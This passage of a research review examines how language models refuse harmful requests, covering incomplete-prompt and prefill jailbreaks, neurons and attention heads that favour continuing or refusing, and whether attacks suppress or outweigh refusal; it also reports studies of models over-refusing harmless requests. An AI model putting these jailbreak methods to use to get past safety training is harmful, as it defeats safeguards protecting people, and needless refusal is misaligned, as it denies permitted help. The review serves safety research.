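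Reasoning models can also reason their way to a refusal after a helpful start. In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected harmless requests that two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models had refused, and had another model rate each step of the reasoning from 1 (refusing) to 5 (actively helpful). They kept the cases that began at 4 or above. The average score started above 4.5 and kept falling after a first unnecessary doubt, often to below 2 in the second half. The scores had to fall at some point because the researchers selected cases that ended in refusal. The study shows that the decline was gradual, but it doesn't measure how often a model has such a doubt and still helps.

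Both groups then tried to teach recovery. Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more probable. They took 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse and, for some of them, prefilled the model's reasoning with over-cautious text from another model. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a model that followed the prefilled text into a refusal scored poorly. The training also included harmful requests and mathematics problems.

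The benefit for harmless requests varied by model. In an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests cut helpfulness on XSTest from 90.4% to 78.0%, while reinforcement learning with prefilled mistakes raised it to 91.9%. In a 14-billion-parameter model, both methods raised it from 96.0% to 96.8%. None of these XSTest runs began with a prefilled refusal, so they measure how often the models refuse by mistake, not how often they recover after starting to refuse.

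In one published example, a model recovers from a mistaken refusal. Peng and colleagues gave two models a harmless programming question, along with reasoning that called it unsafe and said the model would not give instructions. The model with ordinary training went on to refuse. The other continued with "Instead, I'll offer alternative solutions" and then explained how to do what the user had asked, without ever taking back the refusal. The word "instead" let it help while staying consistent with the text already there, much as "However" let Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse after a compliant sentence.

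Zhu and colleagues wrote training examples that begin with helpful reasoning about a harmless request, switch to a mistaken decision to refuse it as harmful, and then correct the mistake. Of their 1,000 training examples, 200 were of this kind, and the other 800 taught the opposite correction on harmful requests. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 16.8% of XSTest's harmless requests. It refused 42.0% after training on 1,000 examples of faultless safety reasoning from an earlier method, and 18.0% after training on the examples with corrected mistakes. The method therefore avoided most of the extra refusals that safety training usually brings, but it did not reduce refusals below the starting point. A larger share of harmless-request examples lowered mistaken refusals further but made the model somewhat less resistant to harmful requests.

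The way researchers count refusals can hide both mistakes and recoveries. Zhu and colleagues searched for typical refusal phrases. Yang and colleagues checked a similar search against human labels on a reasoning model's answers to 50 harmful requests, and it caught only 36% of the refusals. A phrase search can also count an answer that apologises and then helps as a refusal. Kim and Kim used a language model to judge the answers, but they told it to separate genuine compliance from partial refusals, so an answer that refused in its first sentence and helped in its second probably would not have counted as a success.

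## Do other models also wait for the end of a sentence?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's late refusal was a single answer to a single prompt. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in models that anyone can download. They gave each model 210 harmful questions, both as complete questions and as unfinished sentences. To make the unfinished versions, they replaced the question mark with a comma and usually added a short connecting phrase, leaving the model to finish the sentence. Unfinished questions drew more harmful answers, and most refusals came after the sentence had ended. Both results fit the idea that models wait for a sentence boundary, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the boundary from that of having more harmful text to recognise.

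The researchers tested chat versions of Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 32 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), along with the base version of the Llama model. Their main text describes six types of question with 30 questions each, but the appendix lists seven types, which matches the stated total of 210 questions. "Six" is probably a slip that doesn't affect the rates.

In these tests the user supplied the unfinished sentence, whereas Claude had begun its own. Kim and colleagues also seem to have run most of their tests without a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's answer. Without those markers, a model continues the user's text. In one published example, Qwen3-32B followed a complete harmful question with another sentence in the user's voice. The tests therefore put the models under strong pressure to finish the sentence,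 but in conditions that users of chat assistants rarely meet.

### Locating the refusal

Kim and colleagues split each answer into the text before the sentence-ending token, the token itself (a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark), and the text after it. Their version of refusal distance counts the tokens before the first refusal phrase, and they assume that all of those tokens are harmful.

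Suppose the sentence ends at token e and the refusal distance is d. If d is smaller than e, the refusal interrupts the sentence. If d equals e, the refusal begins immediately after the full stop, as it did in Claude's answer. If d is larger, the model wrote at least part of another sentence first. If a model waits for the end of the sentence and then refuses, many of its refusals should occur at d = e. Kim and colleagues report that refusals were more common after the sentence ended than before, but they count refusals in every later sentence as "after".

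The assumption that every token before a refusal is harmful often fails in ordinary answers. *Kelp* (2025), a study of safeguards that monitor an answer while the model writes it, used a language model to find the first harmful word in each sample. That word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of samples. Refusal distance is therefore a better measure of how late a refusal comes than of how much harm came before it.

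The positions may also be inaccurate, and measuring whether models wait for a full stop requires precise ones. Kim and colleagues asked a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to judge each answer and give the character position where refusal language first appeared, but language models are unreliable at counting characters. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their judge to copy the first 4 to 12 words of the refusal exactly, so that software could find them. They also told the judge to start at the clause that declines, even in the middle of a sentence.

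### How much more harm did unfinished questions produce?

The judge scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 1, and Kim and colleagues counted any score above 0 as harmful compliance. This gave rates of 26.4% for complete questions and 38.4% for unfinished ones. But under their instructions to the judge, answers that score up to 0.2 contain no harmful content. When they counted only scores above 0.2, the rates were 22.5% and 35.6%, and with a cut-off of 0.5 they were 13.8% and 25.0%. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 percentage points, so it doesn't depend on the lenient cut-off.

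The judge also rated answers as harmful more often than people did. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the judge rated 32.9% of the responses to complete questions as harmful, and 63.3% of the responses to one kind of unfinished question. People rated 24.8% and 47.1% as harmful. The gap is about 30 points in the judge's ratings and 22 in the human ratings, which is still large. A larger Llama model and OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged far fewer answers, also found more harm after unfinished questions than after complete ones.

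The chat template made a bigger difference. With the template, the Llama model's rates were 16.7% for complete questions and 18.2% for unfinished ones, compared with 32.9% and 57.9% without it. Sampling error on 210 questions is about 2.6 points, so the 1.5-point gap with the template could be chance. The template may narrow the gap because the marker that opens the model's turn works like a sentence boundary, in that almost any sentence can follow it. But this doesn't explain Qwen3-4B, whose gap grew from 8 points without the template to 23 points with it.

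An earlier workshop paper, *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2025), separately reported how often a harmful answer later turned into a refusal. The table covers questions that ended with a phrase introducing a method.

| Model | Harmful answers, complete questions | Harmful answers, unfinished questions | Share of harmful answers to unfinished questions that turned into refusals |
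|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1% | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 42% | 71% |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 13% | 53% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 10% | 67% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 59% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | 0% | 73% | 4% |

The last column shows each model's rate of mid-response recovery. All six models had to finish the same kind of sentence, but Gemma-3-4B nearly always refused afterwards, while the base Llama model almost never did. The rates vary much more than one would expect if grammar alone decided the outcome. The end of a sentence seems to give a model an opportunity to refuse, and the model's training determines how often it does. The base model's 0% on complete questions comes from its usually ending its output at once, not from caution.

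The Llama chat model gave harmful answers to complete questions about 10% of the time in the workshop paper and 32.9% of the time in the later one, although both papers used 210 questions and the same judging model. The later paper's looser definition of harm may account for part of the difference. The comparisons within each paper are more reliable than the absolute rates.

### Connecting phrases

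Kim and colleagues sorted their connecting phrases into nine kinds. Some announce a method, an example, a tool or the first item in a sequence. Others introduce numbered steps, signal agreement, cite a source, present the request as hypothetical, or suggest that the previous text needs correcting. Phrases that announced a method or introduced numbered steps led to the most harm. Hypothetical and corrective phrases led to less harm than the complete question did.

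The researchers suggest that a hypothetical phrase turns the request into a scenario, which puts some distance between the answer and real instructions. They suggest that a corrective phrase interrupts the sentence and may prompt the model to reassess what came before. They did not test these explanations. They describe both kinds of phrase in their appendix as resembling known attacks, but note that a correction could also leave room to refuse.

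Completion pressure is a simpler explanation for the corrective phrases. A sentence that begins by correcting the request can continue into a refusal, so the model can refuse without starting a new sentence or changing direction. The hypothetical phrases are harder to explain this way, because a hypothetical opening usually leads to a description of the scenario.

The phrases also help to separate the effect of grammar from that of consistency. A refusal can't grammatically follow a phrase that announces a method. It can follow a label for a numbered step, yet those labels were still among the most effective phrases. Their effect must come mostly from autoregressive consistency, because a list of steps has begun and a refusal would not be a step.

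Every kind of phrase both leaves the sentence open and influences the content of what follows. A bare comma would be a cleaner test. Kim and colleagues included one when they repeated the experiment on 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, but they reported a single rate for the comma and the nine kinds of phrase together. Harmful compliance rose from 59.0% for complete prompts to 75.1% for unfinished ones.

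### Telling the model not to stop

The researchers also added an instruction to keep writing without ending the sentence. In the later paper, this substantially increased the refusal distance. In the workshop paper, it raised harmful answers from about 30% to 50% and reduced refusals from 45% to 27%. Both results agree with the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused later when it had no sentence endings available.

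But besides removing sentence endings, the instruction asks for a long answer. Refusals are usually short, so a model that follows instructions would refuse less often even if full stops had no special role. To test the effect of sentence endings separately, the researchers would need an instruction that asks for equally long answers but allows full stops.

### Neurons that end or continue a sentence

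To find a mechanism, Kim and colleagues looked at individual neurons in the MLP layers. They recorded each neuron's activity X at every token, and set Y to 1 at the end of a sentence and 0 elsewhere. They then computed the correlation

r = covariance of X and Y ÷ square root of (variance of X × variance of Y).

Kim and colleagues called a neuron a "termination" neuron if r was at least 0.25. In the workshop paper, they found that these neurons were most common at the token just before the punctuation mark, and that the correlations grew stronger in later layers.

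To find "continuation" neurons, the researchers compared two instructions, one to keep writing without concluding and the other to stop immediately if the content was harmful. They collected the neurons active near sentence endings under each instruction, then removed from the "keep writing" set every neuron that also appeared in the "stop" set. This left 168 of 444 neurons in the final layer of Qwen3-4B and 33 of 175 in that of Gemma-3-4B. Across the whole network, the remaining neurons made up less than 1% of MLP neurons.

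The researchers then multiplied the activity of each group by 0.25, 2 or 4 while the model wrote. Raising the multiplier for termination neurons from 0.25 to 2 made the models refuse sooner and write fewer harmful answers. At 4, the models refused less often than at 2 and wrote unrelated text instead. Strengthening continuation neurons increased the share of harmful answers. Neither paper describes a control that scales an equally large group of randomly chosen neurons.

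Kwon's *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* illustrates why such a control matters. Kwon replaced a small model's internal state at the start of a compliant answer with the average state from harmful prompts, and the model refused every time. The average state from harmless prompts had the same effect, so the refusals came from the disruption, not from information about harm. Kim and colleagues' results are less open to this objection, since strengthening the two groups of neurons had opposite effects on harm. Testing a random group would show how much of each effect comes from disruption.

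Other results make it doubtful that the continuation neurons deal specifically with sentences. Strengthening them made the model answer more harmless requests and refuse fewer harmful ones on XSTest, whose requests are complete sentences, so the neurons may affect refusal in general. In one example in the workshop paper, the researchers also reversed the subtraction, keeping neurons that appeared only under the "stop" instruction. As they raised the multiplier, the text before the full stop grew from 25 to 69 characters, nearly the same as the growth from 25 to 66 for the original group, although the two groups were supposed to be opposites.

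Scaling the continuation neurons by smaller multipliers did little damage to general ability, although the evidence comes mainly from one model. Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was 42.8% without scaling, 42.6% with a multiplier of 2 and 35.5% with a multiplier of 4. Gemma-3-4B scored 24% to 25% at every setting, about what guessing among four options would give, so the test couldn't have detected damage in that model.

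None of the workshop paper's interventions produced a truly abrupt refusal, so Kim and colleagues also tried training a model to refuse in the middle of a sentence, with limited success. The neurons may be only part of the mechanism, since attention heads could also favour continuing or refusing.

### The boundary or the amount of harmful text?

Refusals could fall mostly after the first sentence simply because most of the answer does. Suppose the first sentence ends after 15 tokens, the answer could run to 165, and a refusal is equally likely to begin at any token. Then 150 of the 165 possible starting points, or 91%, come after the first sentence, even though the full stop has no effect.

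The model has written more harmful text by the time it reaches a later token, so a late refusal might instead mean that it needed more evidence to recognise the harm. This rival explanation is more substantial, and it played a part in Claude's answer.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by matching answers for length. They would prefill pairs of harmful answers that are identical except that the last token is a full stop in one and a comma in the other, then sample many continuations of each to estimate how often a refusal begins immediately after that token.

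- If the boundary matters, h(n, 1) will be higher than h(n, 0) for the same n.
- If only the amount of harmful text matters, the two will be equal and will both rise with n.

Both effects could occur together, and Claude's answer suggests that they do. Kim and colleagues report no length-matched comparison.

Late recognition explains their questions less convincingly than it explains the puzzle, because their questions state the harmful request openly. Experiments in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) suggest that a model can recognise harm in a prompt before it reaches the end of a sentence. The researchers intervened either at the token where the refusal signal first appeared, just after the harmful concept, or at the last token of the prompt. When the interventions covered only one or three tokens, the earlier position had the larger effect. In one model, refusals peaked above 60%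 at that position, compared with about 30% at the last token. The difference disappeared with six-token interventions, probably because the prompts were so short that the two ranges overlapped.

A missing question mark could still matter in another way, because models sometimes store information on punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, could answer questions almost as well when only the full stops and question marks kept their activity in the later layers. Removing only the activity on those marks made its answers much worse. The pattern was weaker in a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model. In the Gemma model, punctuation was sufficient in some layers but never both necessary and sufficient. Replacing a question mark with a comma might therefore remove useful information in some models as well as leave the sentence open.

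### What happens deeper in an answer

Prefilling tests more directly whether additional harmful text leads to refusal. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, prefilled harmful answers at lengths from a few dozen to 2,500 tokens and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal. Without a prefill, most models refused nearly every harmful request. After 25 prefilled tokens, refusal rates on one set of requests fell below 10%, including for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

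These refusal rates did not rise with length, as they should have if more harmful text were enough to trigger a refusal. Reaching the end of a sentence isn't enough either, since 50 tokens will usually include at least one sentence ending, and the models still rarely refused. The prefilled text came from another model that the researchers had fine-tuned to give harmful answers, so the usual weakness of prefilling applies. The search for refusal phrases could also have missed some refusals.

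Zhang and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity. Partway through an answer, they inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and they trained a simple classifier on the activity at those markers. It separated harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy across several families of models. As the answer grew longer, the distinction became clearer at the inserted markers but less clear at the last token the model had written. Longer harmful answers therefore gave the models more evidence, but that evidence wasn't readily available at the position where they chose the next token.

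Inserting the turn markers also brought the refusals back, with Claude Sonnet 4 refusing more than 95% of the time even after 500 prefilled tokens. The existing text is the same with and without the markers, so this is close to a length-matched comparison, and it shows that the kind of position strongly affects refusal. But a turn marker is a much stronger break than a full stop, and safety training has taught models to refuse immediately after one. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an inserted line break carried a weaker harm signal than the turn markers did.

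Kwon's study varied position by adding the internal direction that represents harm to different parts of a model's answer. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and its answers began with a prefilled compliant opening. Adding the direction to the first half of the answer led to refusals in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it throughout. Adding it only to the second half, at double strength, led to refusals in 6%. Late harm signals had little effect, which counts against the idea that recognition alone explains late refusals. The answers were only about 18 tokens long after the opening, so the test doesn't cover what happens over several sentences.

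There is little evidence about how larger models handle unfinished sentences. Kim and colleagues report that more recent models resisted unfinished questions better. They also tested two commercial models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Average harm scores for the nine kinds of phrase ranged from 0.052 to 0.095 on GPT-3.5-turbo and from 0.017 to 0.041 on GPT-4o. The judge's instructions describe scores in this range as harmless, and the paper gives no comparable scores for complete questions. Labels for numbered steps, among the most effective phrases on the open models, had the lowest score on GPT-4o. Safety restrictions on the companies' services often cut off answers from Claude and other GPT models, which prevented a full comparison. The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier.

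## Is refusal suppressed, or only outweighed?

After Claude 3.5 Haiku restated the harmful request in its own words, its features related to making the weapon were about 80% as active as on the direct request, but it had only about a 5% chance of starting a direct refusal. Researchers have two explanations for this kind of gap. Parts of the model may act against refusal and weaken it, or the refusal signal may be intact but outweighed by ordinary text prediction, which makes continuing the answer more probable.

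The two accounts point to different remedies. If some component suppresses refusal, developers could find it and weaken it. If continuing merely scores higher than refusing, the cause is the model's ability to write coherent text, which developers want to keep, so they would have to strengthen refusal instead. The evidence that refusal is only outweighed is strongest for prefilled answers, which resemble Claude's half-written sentence. The best evidence for suppression comes from jailbreaks that reword the request.

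### The same probabilities from two mechanisms

Suppose a model running at a temperature of 1 has only two options at each token, to continue its answer or to begin a refusal. In this invented example, continuing scores 6 points higher than refusing in the middle of a sentence, but only 1 point higher at a sentence boundary. The softmax formula gives the probability of refusing as 1 ÷ (1 + e^lead), where the lead is the difference between the two scores and e is about 2.718.

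| Position | Lead of continuing | Probability of refusal | Probability after raising refusal by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sentence | 6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Sentence boundary | 1 | 27% | 73% |

Refusal is only outweighed in this example. Its score can be the same mid-sentence and at the sentence boundary, while the score for continuing drops at the boundary because no single next word is needed there. Raising refusal's score by 2 points makes it more likely than continuing at the boundary, but still unlikely at any one token mid-sentence. If continuing leads refusal by 6 points throughout a 20-token sentence, the chance of a refusal before the full stop is about 5%. The extra 2 points raise that chance to about 30%, so the model would still usually finish the sentence first.

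Suppression and outweighing can produce the same output probabilities. If refusal is only outweighed, it might score 10 while continuing scores 16, a lead of 6. If continuing scores only 10 but some component has cut refusal from 10 to 4, the lead is also 6. To tell the two mechanisms apart, a researcher has to measure the refusal signal inside the model and find out whether anything lowers it.

To show that refusal is suppressed, a researcher has to find a component whose removal makes the refusal signal stronger. A weak signal alone is not enough, because the signal may never have formed. For example, the model might not have recognised the request as harmful, as happened with Claude at the puzzle word.

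### Heads that favour continuing and heads that favour refusing

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for opposing parts in two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took an affirmative opening that breaks off mid-sentence and placed it either inside the user's message or at the start of the model's answer, as a prefill. The Llama model complied with none of the harmful requests in three test sets when the opening was in the user's message, but with 16% of them in one set and 58% in another when the same opening was a prefill.

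To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching. They ran the model on both versions of a prompt, copied the activity of each attention head, one at a time, from one run into the other, and measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved. Most heads made little difference, and the influential ones in the Llama model were mainly in its middle and late layers. The printed formula for this step gives its highest value to a head that changes nothing, so the description probably reverses the direction of the copying. The later tests depend on the formula only for the choice of heads.

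The researchers then set each of the ten most influential heads to zero. They called a head a safety head if harmful compliance rose and a continuation head if it fell. Kim and colleagues had sorted neurons in a similar way. Finally, Deng and colleagues removed or strengthened up to three heads of each type in the Llama model. The table gives the harmful compliance rate when three heads were changed at a time.

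| Change to the model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 24.0% | 58.0% |
| Remove three safety heads | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Remove three continuation heads | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Remove three random heads | 15.6% | 23.0% | 58.0% |
| Multiply three safety heads by 5 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Multiply three continuation heads by 5 | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

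Removing random heads barely changed the rate, so the effects of removal are specific to the heads the researchers chose. But they had defined the two types by how removing a head changed compliance, so the removal results partly follow from that definition. Strengthening the heads is a more independent test and gave the largest effects, but Deng and colleagues report no random-head control for it. Multiplying a head's activity by 5 is also a large change that could disturb the model in other ways.

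Removing three continuation heads left 70% to 83% of the harmful compliance in place. If particular heads cause the model to continue, there must be many of them, or other parts of the network must have the same effect.

These tests can't distinguish suppression from outweighing, because the researchers measured only whether the model complied. A continuation head could raise the score of the next word in the sentence or lower the score of a refusal, and compliance would increase either way. The researchers also stopped each answer after 32 tokens and searched it for refusal phrases, so the test misses many refusals that come after a long first sentence and counts those answers as compliant.

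The safety heads also had different functions in the two models. When the researchers asked the Llama model whether a request was harmful, it answered yes for 89% of harmful requests normally but only 51.5% without its safety heads. The Qwen model answered yes for 97.1% with or without its safety heads, but for only 44.6% when they were strengthened fivefold. Deng and colleagues conclude that the Llama heads mainly recognise harm, while the Qwen heads mainly carry out the refusal and, when made too strong, push the model towards "No". A simpler possibility is that the fivefold increase damaged the Qwen model's ability to answer the question.

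### Both patterns in one model

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) measured refusal more directly, using seven kinds of jailbreak on five models from the Llama and Vicuna families. For each attention head, the researchers computed how much its output raised a typical refusal token relative to a typical affirmative token. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, one head stood out for refusal and another for affirmation. They then recorded how active each of these heads was under attack, scaled so that 1 was the refusal head's usual level on harmful requests and the affirmation head's usual level on harmless ones.

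Two of the attacks, GCG and PAIR, left the refusal head at 1.00 and raised the affirmation head to 0.98. Outweighing would look like this, with a refusal signal at full strength beside a strong signal to comply. Under the DeepInception attack, the affirmation head was at 1.00, but the refusal head fell to 0.10. AutoDAN produced neither pattern clearly, with the refusal head at 0.76 and the affirmation head at 0.02.

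He and colleagues conclude that all jailbreaks suppress refusal components and enhance affirmative ones, but their own figures for GCG and PAIR on this model contradict the claim about suppression. Even the fall under DeepInception may not be suppression, because that attack rewrites the request, and a classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts rated the rewritten version as safe at every layer. The refusal head may have been less active because little evidence of harm reached it.

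The researchers also tracked the two heads token by token. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active at first and the model began to refuse, but the head's activity then faded and the model gave a useful answer to the harmful request. So the balance between the two signals can change within an answer. Here it moved away from refusal, the opposite of what happened in Claude's late refusal.

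*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that the mechanism varies between jailbreaks. Different attacks strengthen or weaken different internal concepts, it argues, and a single attack may work differently on different topics. Its method looks for the smallest set of changes that makes a model refuse a particular successful jailbreak, and needed about six changes on average in a Llama chat model. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), researchers removed a jailbreak circuit comprising about 5% of the connections in a model's internal graph, and the model then refused instead of opening with an affirmative word. A refusal must therefore have been available to the model under the attack, but the result doesn't show whether the circuit lowered the score of refusing or raised the score of complying.

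### Evidence for suppression

The most direct evidence for suppression comes from a study of features that stay inactive. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, point out that about 99% of features are inactive on any given prompt, and that attribution graphs leave them out. A feature can be inactive because the input gives it no reason to activate, or because the input does drive it but other active features hold it down. To separate these cases, they compute two quantities for each feature f. The first is its drive, which measures how far the model's internal state points in the direction that activates f. The second is

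suppression of f = the sum over suppressors s of |w(s, f)| × a(s),

where a suppressor is an active feature with a negative weight w into f, and a(s) is its activity.

Swain and Dutta tested five models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They first switched off one feature at a time to find those on which refusal depends. Switching off one feature in Gemma-3-4B turned 82.5% of the tested refusals into compliance. They then used an automated attack to reword refused requests until the instruction-trained models complied, and compared the same features before and after the rewording. In Qwen3-8B, suppression of the two most important features more than tripled, and their activity fell by 55% to 60%. Six of the ten features they examined in this model showed both changes.

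Rewording the prompt changes the input as well as the suppression, so the researchers also kept the prompt fixed and multiplied the suppressors' activity by 8. The target features' activity fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals turned into compliance. Multiplying random active features from the same layers by 8 lowered the target features' activity by 6% and turned 5% of refusals into compliance. This shows that suppressing such features can make a model comply.

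When Swain and Dutta reversed the experiment, by weakening the suppressors during a successful jailbreak or restoring the target feature's activity directly, the model rarely went back to refusing. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that jailbreaks succeed mainly by suppressing refusal. They conclude that several features contribute to refusal, so restoring one is not enough. The result would also make sense if the jailbreak had made continuing much more likely than refusing, since a modest rise in the refusal signal would then change little.

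An earlier study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), argues instead that successful attacks route around the model's safety mechanisms without switching them off. The researchers compared 30 pairs of prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each pairing a harmless request with an attack. They measured how much the weights of the strongest paths in the harmless prompt's attribution graph changed under attack, and called this rerouting. Rerouting correlated with attack success (r = 0.461), while their measure of suppression did not (r = −0.127).

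The study is weak evidence against suppression. Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. The suppression measure was zero for 23 of the 30 pairs, but it counts features that were active on the harmless prompt and much less active on the attack. A harmless prompt is unlikely to activate safety features. The graphs also covered at most the first ten layers, whereas He and colleagues found the main refusal and affirmation heads of the same model in layers 21 and 26.

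The rerouting result is also fragile. Wagle and colleagues ran 500 more pairs in which the harmless and harmful prompts had unrelated topics, and the measure was exactly zero every time because the two graphs shared no paths to compare. In the four successful attacks from the original set, removing the three features that the attack had strengthened most never restored refusal. The researchers describe the pattern as specific to attacks that lead the model from a harmless topic to a related harmful one.

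Further evidence for suppression comes from models that write out their reasoning before answering. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's internal state how likely it was to refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the fall to a small group of attention heads, and removing 3% of them brought the rate of harmful compliance below 10%.

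The heads lower a classifier's estimate of refusal, and removing them brings refusal back, which looks like suppression. But the researchers trained the classifier on the last layer, whose state directly determines the scores of all possible next tokens. The estimate could therefore fall because refusal became weaker or because another option became stronger.

### When the format leaves no room for refusal

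A multiple-choice question forces the model's next token to be a letter, much as a half-written sentence forces it to be one of a few words. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B questions that test hazardous knowledge, both as open questions and with four lettered options. The models often refused the open versions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for the questions they refused most often in open form. With lettered options, they answered those questions about as accurately as the rest.

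The researchers estimated the next token from the internal state at each layer. On open questions, the probability of a refusal in the Llama model grew gradually from about layer 11. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of a refusal stayed near zero at every layer.

They then removed the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions the model usually refused in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to about 65%, and that of the refusal token rose from about 0.7% to about 5%. Removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

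Epifantsev and colleagues interpret this as letter selection suppressing refusal, but another explanation is possible. The refusal token became about eight times as likely relative to the correct letter, which is a change of about 2 points in the gap between their scores. Removing heads that raise the letters' scores could produce that change without affecting the score for refusing.

A second measurement suggests that the refusal signal was weak before the letter heads could have affected it. At layer 11, the component of the Llama model's internal state along the refusal direction was about three times as large on the open questions as on the multiple-choice versions. Whatever determined the letter at layers 15 to 18 can't have lowered the signal at layer 11, because information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones. The multiple-choice format seems to have kept much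 of the refusal signal from forming, and the letter heads then outweighed the signal that did form. In Qwen3-8B, the difference along the refusal direction was much smaller, and removing the letter heads brought back less refusal.

### An intact harm signal in a prefilled answer

Prefilling is a cleaner test because it leaves the request unchanged. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* prefilled replies to 100 harmful requests with a compliant opening, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate fell from 100% to 3%. The author, Alex Kwon, had trained a classifier that used the model's internal state at the end of the prompt to rate how harmful each request was. The requests that the model now answered scored 0.975 on average, about the same as those it refused without the prefill (0.966). Harmless requests scored 0.055.

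The prefilled words could not have changed the harm signal at the end of the prompt, because they come after it and a transformer computes its state at each position only from that position and earlier ones. The comparison still shows that the model had represented the harm clearly and complied anyway, so a failure to recognize the harm cannot explain these answers.

A weaker opening gave a more informative result. The model still refused 41 requests and did not refuse the other 29, and the strength of the harm signal helped predict which ones it would refuse. The predictions scored between 0.63 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Seventy requests are a small sample, but the pattern agrees with the invented scores above, where a stronger refusal signal changes the outcome when continuing has a small lead and makes little difference when the lead is large.

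Adding the harm direction back into the answer restored some refusals, but only if it was added to the early part. Adding it only to the tokens the model generated, and not to the prefilled words, restored 3% at most. In another experiment, Kwon computed the average difference between the model's state when it refused and its state after a prefill, and added this difference to the first half of new answers. Refusals returned in 74% of cases, compared with none for a random change of the same size. So the model could still refuse if its state was changed strongly enough early in the answer.

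### What holds the answer on course

Kwon then tested whether the model kept complying because it attended to the prefilled words.

1. While the model generated its first nine tokens, Kwon removed all attention from those tokens to the prefilled words. The heads redistributed that attention to other positions.
2. In a control, Kwon removed the same total amount of attention from other words in the prompt.
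3. In a further test, Kwon made the same cut later in the answer.

The early cut raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%. The rate was 1% in the control and 4% after the late cut. Halving the attention had no effect. The share of answers with harmful procedural content fell from 51% to 18% after the early cut and was 50% in the control.

The result so far also fits suppression, since the prefilled words might activate something that inhibits refusal. To check this, Kwon ran the same test on the base version of the model. The early cut reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while the control left them at 64%. In a 7-billion-parameter base model, the early cut reduced them from 68% to 30%, and the control reduced them to 66%.

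A base model that has never learned to refuse has no refusal to suppress, yet its answers depended on the opening in the same way. Kwon therefore concludes that the prefill works mainly through autoregressive consistency. Safety training determines what the model does when this effect weakens. The chat model often refuses, while the base model's text degrades.

The base models that Yu and colleagues tested refused some harmful requests, and a prefill could in principle suppress those refusals. But the base models in Kwon's test lost more than half of their harmful continuations when they could not attend to the opening, so the opening was clearly supporting those continuations, even if it also suppressed refusals.

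A small difference between the chat model and the base model remained. Kwon found that when the cut made the compliant continuation less probable, 0.24 of the freed probability went to refusal tokens in the chat model, compared with 0.03 in the base model. Safety training had therefore left a tendency to refuse that the opening had held back.

This remainder doesn't have to be suppression either. When one token becomes less probable, softmax shares the freed probability among the others in proportion to the probabilities they already had. If refusal was the second most likely option in the chat model, it would receive a large share even if nothing had suppressed it. Kwon writes that the test cannot distinguish a suppressed refusal that recovers from one that was already the next most likely option.

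Kwon also traced a second route, through the MLP layers at the first few positions of the answer. Blocking the prefill's influence along this route lowered the probability of compliant tokens by 21 percentage points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 in the controls. It did not noticeably raise the probability of refusal in either model. The remaining part of the effect, which is specific to safety training, must come from somewhere else.

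These experiments explain only part of the attack, since the model still failed to refuse about three-quarters of the requests after the early cut. The cut couldn't affect the first generated token, which the model computes at the last prefilled word. The full set of tests covers only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the prefill was less effective even without the cut, and the cut did not clearly restore refusals, although it reduced harmful content.

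### Refusal that builds up over several tokens

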